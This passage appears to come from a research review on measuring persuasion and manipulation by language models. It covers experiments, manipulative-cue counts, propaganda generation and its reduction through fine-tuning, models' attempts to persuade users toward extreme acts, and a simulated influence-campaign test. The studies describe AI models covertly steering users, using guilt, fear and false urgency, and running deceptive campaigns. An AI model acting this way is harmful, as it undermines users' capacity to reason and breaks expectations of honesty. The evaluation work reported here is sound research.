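To isolate the effect of style, researchers need texts that make the same claims in different words. For the standing-desk reply, they could start with a fixed list of facts and write a plain version, one with metaphors and one with lists of three. People who don't know the study's purpose would check that the versions contain the same facts. The researchers would then match the lengths, assign readers at random, and measure attitudes before and after reading. They would need several topics and several examples of each style, because a single metaphor might fail to persuade only because it was poorly chosen.

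The difference between versions is likely to be small, so the experiment must be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual threshold,

readers per version ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If changes in attitude have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 1,600 readers per version, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 6,400. An experiment with a class of 62 students could detect only a very large effect.

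Some studies have come close to this design. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions, read an AI's reply and rate them again. The replies varied in detail (high or low) and confidence (low, medium or high), and each participant saw all six combinations. Detailed replies with medium confidence changed beliefs most. Very confident replies also strengthened or weakened beliefs, but made fewer people switch sides.

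Varying the detail changes the content, so only the confidence levels come close to testing style. Even they change the claim slightly, since a reply that the 2016 Olympics "might" have been in Rio asserts less than one that they certainly were, and a sensible reader should respond differently. Participants were also more likely to move away from the AI's position when it expressed low confidence, often because they had misunderstood which side it was on. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) controls wording more tightly in its study of explanations written by models. It changes only the words that express confidence, such as "might", "likely" or "definitely", assigns the versions at random and checks that they don't differ in length.

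Warmth and emotion have had modest effects in tests. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant gave the same arguments in a warm or neutral tone, with or without references to the user's background. The neutral version without personal references persuaded most. The personal references added about 21 words, and after the researchers adjusted for length and readability, neither warmth nor personal references had a significant effect on its own. That adjustment is hard to interpret because a warm tone may work partly by making a text easier to read. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) varied the emotional intensity of arguments while preserving their meaning. More than half of people's judgments stayed the same. When judgments changed, emotion more often made an argument seem convincing than unconvincing.

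Readers can rate a text as more convincing without being more persuaded by it. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), participants read texts about artificial sweeteners, either in the original or after the texts had been passed from one AI to another many times. They rated the later versions as more credible, trustworthy and convincing, but were no more willing to use sweeteners after reading them. A researcher who collected only ratings would have concluded that the new wording was more persuasive.

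These experiments suggest that wording can affect readers, but they give no reason to expect it to affect them as much as adding facts does. None tested groups of three or "not X but Y" contrasts, two rhetorical figures that models often overuse.

### Effects after months

Most experiments measure attitudes within minutes of the conversation. In the 2025 political experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the later experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations:

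| Persuader | Effect immediately afterwards (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| People | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The AI's remaining effect was 14% of the original and statistically significant, while the human effect had fallen to 5% and was not significant. This doesn't establish that persuasion by AI lasts longer, because the uncertainty interval for the remaining human effect reached 1.9 points, about a quarter of the original. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

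Long, instant replies may leave readers little time to think of objections. If so, under the elaboration likelihood model, the AI's effect should fade faster than the human one, but the follow-up found no sign of this.

### Covert and open persuasion

People in these experiments are paid to discuss a topic, while ordinary users may never raise it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under more ordinary conditions. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned the participants to three groups:

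- For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued covertly against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- The second group had an unmodified chatbot.
- The third had an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, followed by one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
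|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The last row counts people who would change their vote, so it is not comparable with the points in the earlier experiments. On a five-point scale, 0.49 is about 12% of the range, so the open conversation was about as persuasive as the AI that debated British policy. The covert effect was equivalent to a little over 1 point on a 0–100 scale. The covert change in attitude was statistically significant, but the 1-point change in votes was not.

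This is partly because covert persuasion rarely happened. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even though the researchers added a news story and conversation starters to create more openings. Adjusting for exposure raised the estimated effect only to 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their attitudes changed no more.

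The covert messages were also brief. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing favoured the open conversation too, because its participants answered the questions immediately afterwards. Among people who had an opening for covert persuasion in the last 24 hours, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure but still far below 0.36. (These people selected themselves by what they chatted about, so Velez and colleagues caution against treating that estimate as causal.)

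An appeal to popularity in an everyday answer is more like these brief mentions than like a 14-minute political argument. Effects from experiments with long conversations are therefore a poor guide to how techniques in ordinary replies affect readers. The study also doesn't show that persuasion works better when it is open, because the open conversation contained much more persuasion.

Researchers can test the effect of disclosing persuasive intent by giving people the same kind of conversation and changing only what they are told about its purpose. When Costello and colleagues told one group in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, the AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it did without the warning. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing the intent to persuade made political conversations less persuasive. The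 results may differ because people can check factual claims about a conspiracy whatever the AI's motives, while accepting a one-sided case for a policy depends more on trusting whoever selected the facts.

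## Manipulation and adversarial prompt tests

Researchers who measure only how much people changed their minds can't tell whether a good argument or a trick changed them. To separate the two, researchers need a definition of manipulation, a way to count it, and prompts that produce it often enough to study.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, is open about its aim, and succeeds only if the case survives the person's scrutiny. In these invented examples, a gym's chatbot wants a member to renew:

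| Form of influence | How it works | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives reasons the member can assess | "You came 12 times last month, so each visit cost you £2.50." |
| Manipulation | Weakens or bypasses the member's reasoning | "After all your trainer has done for you, you'd just walk away?" |
| Deception | Creates a false belief | "The price doubles tomorrow" (it doesn't) |
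| Coercion | Takes away acceptable alternatives | "If you leave, we'll tell your employer about your injury." |

Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Coercion is separate, because someone who gives in to a threat may have reasoned well about bad options.

True statements are harder to classify. Suppose a pill raises the risk of a blood clot from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and a chatbot warns a patient that it "doubles your risk". Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as exaggerating a real danger or inventing one. The warning does neither, but a patient who doesn't know the original risk will probably imagine a much larger one. One test is whether the fear would disappear if the patient learned the original risk. If it would, the fear depended on what the chatbot left out. If the pill raised the risk from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2, the same words would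 be a fair warning and fear would be a reasonable response.

Annotators can't always recognise manipulation from the wording alone, and no one can observe whether a model acts "deliberately". So in practice, researchers look at the model's instructions and count cues in its text.

### Propensity and efficacy

Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and according to Akbulut and colleagues, every attempt at manipulation causes it. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for the person. If a chatbot uses guilt to get someone to see a doctor about a lump, it causes process harm, but the outcome is good. If it uses guilt to try to sell a useless supplement and the customer refuses, it causes process harm but no outcome harm.

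The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That standard is hard to apply before a model is released, because developers can observe the model's behaviour but not yet its effects on users.

Researchers measure process harm by propensity, which is how often a model produces manipulative cues under stated conditions. They measure outcome harm by efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change. Efficacy doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation, because a manipulative conversation usually contains ordinary arguments too, and either could change a person's beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure *persuasive* efficacy.

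### Three uses of the same prompt

The prompt "Persuade this customer to renew today" could be an instruction to a shop's chatbot or part of an experiment or safety test. What researchers can learn from the reply depends on why someone sent the prompt and what the reply is compared with.

| | Ordinary prompt design | Elicitation for measurement | Adversarial prompt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Get a useful text | Produce enough of one kind of text to measure | Find failures |
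| What varies | Anything, until the text is good enough | One planned feature, with the rest held fixed | Anything that might cause a failure |
| What people score | Usefulness for the task | Rates across all replies | Whether a failure occurs, and how bad it is |
| What the result supports | This prompt works for this task | How behaviour differs between the stated conditions | This failure is possible |

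A shop that uses a prompt to increase renewals would keep it if renewals went up. A researcher would send the prompt hundreds of times, do the same with a plain request for information, and compare how often the two sets of replies contain false urgency. A tester would try the prompt and many other wordings to see whether any of them makes the model invent a deadline.

The tester's result can't be used as a failure rate. If every wording has a 1% chance of producing an invented deadline, a tester who tries 200 wordings has an 87% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Even after 300 tries without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. That estimate doesn't apply to people who want the model to fail, because they will look for wordings that work rather than send similar requests.

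People can also use persuasion on models. Poungpeth and colleagues labeled chatbot replies using a scheme of 40 techniques from research on persuasive wording in requests to models. Such wording can make some models more likely to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. The labels also fit chatbot replies fairly well, because an appeal to authority looks much the same whether it is addressed to a model or a person. But evidence that a technique works on models doesn't show that it works on people, because getting a model to comply with a request is a different outcome from changing a person's beliefs.

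### Google DeepMind's experiments in three countries

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published the most extensive study so far of manipulation by a language model. They ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India). The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition, how to divide an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and which of two invented supplements to take.

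The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three conditions:

- *Explicit steering*: the model had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues to achieve it.
- *Non-explicit steering*: the model had a covert goal but no instruction to use the cues, and the prompt told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- *Control*: participants read information cards that favoured one side.

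They counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale that the model or cards supported. They counted it as reversed if it crossed the midpoint to that side. These percentages come from the published counts:

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
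| Policy, belief reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, belief reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, belief reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model changed more minds than the cards did on policy and finance. On health, the non-explicitly steered model strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards, and only the explicitly steered model reversed more. This doesn't establish that people are hard to manipulate about their health, because the health cards imitated reviews by people who had tried the supplements and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other subjects, possibly because its safeguards made it follow its instructions closely.

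The experiments also measured actions. Participants could sign a petition, give up part of their bonus for a donation or a supplement trial, or invest extra money in the strategy they had chosen. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards. In the policy experiments, about 40% of people in the two model conditions agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% in the control group. In the finance experiments, about 61% invested their extra money, compared with 52% in the control group. The model had no significant effect on either action in the health experiments.

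Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to agree to act. Researchers therefore cannot rely on a test in one country to predict results in another, or on a test of beliefs to predict behaviour.

#### Counting manipulative cues

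Akbulut and colleagues chose eight cues with the help of outside experts:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- maligning an out-group
- creating doubt about people's surroundings, such as the news media
- creating doubt about their own perception.

In the policy conversations, a model judge flagged at least one of these cues in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning an out-group were the most common.

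The judge had an accuracy of 95%, a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.94 on clear examples that experts had labelled. Its accuracy fell to 57% and its precision to 0.70 on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged and two people had labelled.

In a small further check, experts agreed slightly more with the judge (0.15, corrected for chance) than with people without special training (−0.05). Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has learned a fairly stable concept of the cues. But 0.15 is very low, and the check mainly shows how little people agree about borderline cases. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is better supported than either figure alone, because the same judge labelled both sets of replies and many of its errors should affect both.

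#### Why more cues did not reliably bring more success

Explicit steering more than tripled the share of policy replies with a manipulative cue, but barely changed how often the replies strengthened or reversed beliefs. They strengthened 56% of beliefs with explicit steering and 55% without it, and reversed 49% and 46%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The simplest explanation is that the cues contributed little to the persuasion. Even under explicit steering, about 70% of replies contained no such cues. In both conditions the model argued for one side over at least five exchanges, and in other experiments persuasion rose with the number of factual claims.

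The cues may also have had opposing effects. People were *less* likely to move towards the model's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, but more likely to do so where the model maligned an out-group or created doubt about their surroundings. A total across these cues could therefore rise without any change in persuasion.

These correlations don't establish that appeals to guilt backfire. A model may turn to guilt because someone is already resisting, in which case the guilt didn't cause the resistance. Researchers would have to assign individual cues at random to find out. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many correlations without correcting for their number, so some of them may be due to chance.

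Errors by the judge would make any real link between cues and success look weaker, and the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect. By a rough calculation from the published counts, explicit steering on policy could have reversed anywhere from 3 percentage points fewer beliefs than non-explicit steering to 9 points more. On health, it reversed significantly more (55% versus 41%). Nobody counted cues in the health conversations, so the extra success could have come from the cues or from other changes in how the model argued.

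The study therefore supports measuring propensity and efficacy separately, as Akbulut and colleagues recommend. It doesn't establish that manipulative cues are useless.

### Propaganda on request

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) studied the text of propaganda without measuring its effect on readers. They extracted the main claims of 1,000 news articles and asked three models to turn those claims into both propaganda and neutral reports. The propaganda prompt called for an extreme, one-sided position and an urgent tone.

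Jose and colleagues analysed the articles with detectors based on RoBERTa, a small language model. One detector classified whole articles and had an F1 of 0.98 on its test set. They trained the others partly on the Propaganda Techniques Corpus to detect six techniques in single sentences, with an average F1 of 0.82.

| Model | Flagged when asked for propaganda | Flagged when asked for a neutral report |
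|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |

Three annotators labeled 200 of Llama's articles without seeing the detector's labels. They agreed closely with the detector (kappas from 0.86 to 0.97), so the figures for Llama are well supported. Nobody checked the other two models' articles in the same way. Mistral's 99% is less impressive because the detector also flagged nearly 25% of its neutral reports. Some of those flags may have been correct, though, since more than half of the original claims came from propaganda and a slant could have survived the rewriting.

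#### Compared with human propaganda

GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral all used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving (appeals to national or group feeling) than human propaganda did. GPT-4o used about three times as much flag-waving and four times as many appeals to fear. It used name-calling about as often as people did, while Mistral used it about half as often and Llama about a third as often.

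The prompt probably explains part of the excess. The models were told to be extreme, passionate and urgent, while the writers of the human articles, which came from real publications, were not. Jose and colleagues also counted techniques per article, not per word, so differences in length could affect the comparison.

The detectors also make errors. The flag-waving detector reacts to phrases such as "our state" even in a message of sympathy after an earthquake, and it agreed only moderately with annotators. The detector for casting doubt was so unreliable that the team left it out of the analysis.

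#### Training a model not to write it

Jose and colleagues first gave GPT-4o a system prompt that told it not to produce propaganda, but when the user asked for propaganda, the detector still flagged 99% of the articles. They had more success when they trained Llama 3.1 further, using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of neutral articles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of articles on the same claim and trains the model to prefer the neutral one. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines the two in a single process.

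| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles flagged as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Two annotators checked 50 of the ORPO model's articles and called at least 49 of them non-propaganda. The training clearly reduced propaganda on this kind of request, but these measurements don't show whether it reduced anything else. A model that has learned to prefer neutral articles might also write a dull campaign speech when a candidate legitimately asks for a lively one.

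The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Four other models of that period, GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused the propaganda prompt. The percentages therefore describe only the three models tested, but the methods would work just as well on current ones.

### Attempts to persuade people of harmful things

In 2025, Kowal and colleagues measured whether models would try to persuade, not whether they would succeed, because it would be unethical to test whether a chatbot can recruit real people into terrorism. Their test had 600 topics in six categories, ranging from harmless preferences to conspiracy theories and clearly harmful acts. The system prompt told the tested model to persuade a user of a given statement. GPT-4o played the user, who began by disagreeing, and also judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. GPT-4o was itself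 one of the models tested.

Every model attempted persuasion on all the harmless topics, which is acceptable. On the 100 most extreme topics, GPT-4o attempted persuasion in its first reply 59 times, although it refused all 100 requests for direct help with the same acts. This difference suggests that its safety training covered helping with a crime much better than encouraging one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 attempted persuasion on about 30% of the extreme topics, while some models, including o3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost always refused.

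The judge's labels matched the majority label of three researchers on 84% of replies, with a kappa of 0.66. When Kowal and colleagues gave the same set of conversations about extreme topics to five different judges, the measured attempt rate ranged from 56% to 65%. Judges could not reliably grade how strong an attempt was, so the test records only whether one occurred and counts weak and strong attempts equally.

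#### Newer models

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test in February 2026. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on the extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, compared with the 35% they report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gemini 3 Pro's result depends heavily on its settings. It attempted persuasion on about 90% of the extreme topics when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. Removing two sentences from the prompt, one of which urged the model to try hard, gave a rate of 75%. The reasoning setting made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, whose rates stayed near zero. The claim that Gemini 3 Pro complies with almost any request is therefore fair for one configuration, while the low rates for the other two models appear more robust.

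The 2026 paper also discusses Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which found that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated more often than earlier models but found no evidence that it did so more successfully. Kowal and colleagues point out that on one measure the odds of a reversed belief had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, with error bars that covered almost the whole chart, and conclude that the newer model is probably more effective. An increase is the best guess from those averages, but the uncertainty is so large that the data are nearly as consistent with no change.

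### Simulated influence campaigns

Anthropic tests whether its models could run a whole influence campaign. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, sets out two levels of concern. A model reaches the first if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several skilled actors. It reaches the second if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

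Anthropic ran the test on a version of the model trained without safeguards. The model had several weeks of simulated time on several simulated social media platforms to discourage a candidate's voters or inflame social divisions. The platforms banned accounts and limited posting, so the model had to adapt. Its score fell in the range associated with the second level. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test now appears too easy to show differences between strong models.

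The model usually behaves very differently. In a separate test without a system prompt, it declined 99.67% of 300 election-related requests that broke Anthropic's rules and refused none of 300 legitimate ones. In longer adversarial conversations, about 90% of its responses were appropriate. The election tests estimate how well the safeguards work, while the campaign test estimates what someone could do with the model if every safeguard failed. None of these tests measures whether real voters would believe the posts.

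### What a model does when told to manipulate, and what it tends to do

Writing propaganda whenever someone asks for it shows that a model follows instructions. It isn't enough to conclude that the model *tends* to manipulate, because a tendency should appear when nobody has asked.

In Akbulut and colleagues' data, the measured rate of manipulation depends heavily on that step. They also had Gemini 3 Pro talk to simulated participants, under the same two kinds of steering and under a plain instruction to help the participant reach a decision. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering, 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 1.9% under the plain instruction. Any of these figures could be reported as the rate at which the model manipulates people.

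Even the 8.8% from the human experiments does not measure how common manipulation is in ordinary use. The prompt never mentioned manipulation, but the model had a covert goal, which gave it a reason to manipulate. The 1.9% is closer to ordinary use, but it is so low that the judge's false positives could account for much of it.

#### The argument for testing the worst case

People who want to manipulate others will choose the prompt that works best, so a low average rate across prompts offers little protection against them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists influence operations among the misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* classes harmful manipulation as a form of misuse.

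Worst-case tests can also provide strong reassurance. If a model can't run a manipulation campaign even with its safeguards removed and every encouragement to succeed, developers needn't worry as much about users bypassing those safeguards. A low rate of manipulation in ordinary conversations doesn't provide this reassurance, because it may depend on refusals that a determined user can avoid.

A test that only counts manipulative cues could miss the worst case, depending on how that is defined. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google's description of the risk as models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Because this description concerns the size of the change, a model that persuaded millions of people with accurate, one-sided facts might meet it without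 using any of the eight cues.

#### The argument for testing ordinary use

Most chatbot users never encounter a prompt designed to produce propaganda. Suppose that out of 10,000 replies, one comes from a model instructed to manipulate, 100 from models with a covert goal, and 9,899 from models told only to help. At the rates from the simulated conversations, about 211 replies would contain a manipulative cue, and 188 of those would come from the models told only to help. A developer who tested models only with explicit instructions to manipulate would learn almost nothing about most of the manipulative replies that users read.

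Worst-case results are also difficult to compare between models because they depend on how hard the testers tried. And they can hide whether a model manipulates people unprompted. A model that uses guilt only on request would fail a test that requests it, and so would a model that also uses guilt on people who ask for help with a budget. The first model needs to refuse some instructions, while the second also needs to stop using guilt unprompted.

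Neither approach fully covers the common case of a business giving its chatbot a goal, such as getting members to renew, without mentioning manipulation. Nobody involved has to intend harm, so the business may not look for manipulation, and a filter for malicious requests would find nothing to block. Of the conditions tested here, non-explicit steering is closest to this case. A developer could make that test more realistic by using system prompts from actual businesses and measuring how often the model uses guilt or false urgency when a customer says no.
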